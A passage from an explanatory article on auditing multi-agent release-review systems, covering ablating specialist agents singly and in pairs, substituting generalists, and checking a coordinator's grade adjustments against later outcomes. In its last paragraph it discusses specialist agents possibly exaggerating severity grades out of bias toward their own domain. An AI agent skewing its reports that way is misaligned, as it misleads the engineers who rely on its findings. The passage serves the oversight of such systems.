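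Removing agents one at a time can miss shared influence. If the security and performance agents each report a critical finding, and one such finding is enough to block the release, removing either agent alone doesn't change the decision, so both would appear to have no importance. The overseer should therefore also remove agents in pairs.

The overseer then replaces each specialist with a generalist that has the same tools, evidence and token budget. Suppose the system holds the release in 65 percent of runs with a generalist in place of the security agent, compared with 80 percent with the security agent and 30 percent with neither. Then 35 points of the 50-point difference come from having an agent examine the evidence, and 15 come from the security role. Adding the generalist to the existing three agents also tests whether a less partisan report can moderate the recommendation.

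None of these steps shows how much influence an agent should have. To determine that, the overseer needs cases with known outcomes, such as artificial releases with known costs. In Rajan's tests, for example, the security agent had the largest weight, but removing it raised accuracy from 72.4 to 79.3 percent. The difference was only two samples out of 29, so a developer should repeat the test on more code before dropping the agent.

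There appear to be no published measurements of advocacy bias from an orchestrator in everyday use. An early version of Cruz and Rey-Blanco's pipeline was in production for four months, but their scores come from a benchmark. A company with a system like Cloudflare's could start by counting in its own records how often the coordinator lowers each agent's severity grades and how often engineers later find that a blocked change was safe. It would also have to rerun a sample of changes with the agents in different roles, because an agent whose grades the coordinator often lowers may be biased toward its domain or just bad at grading.
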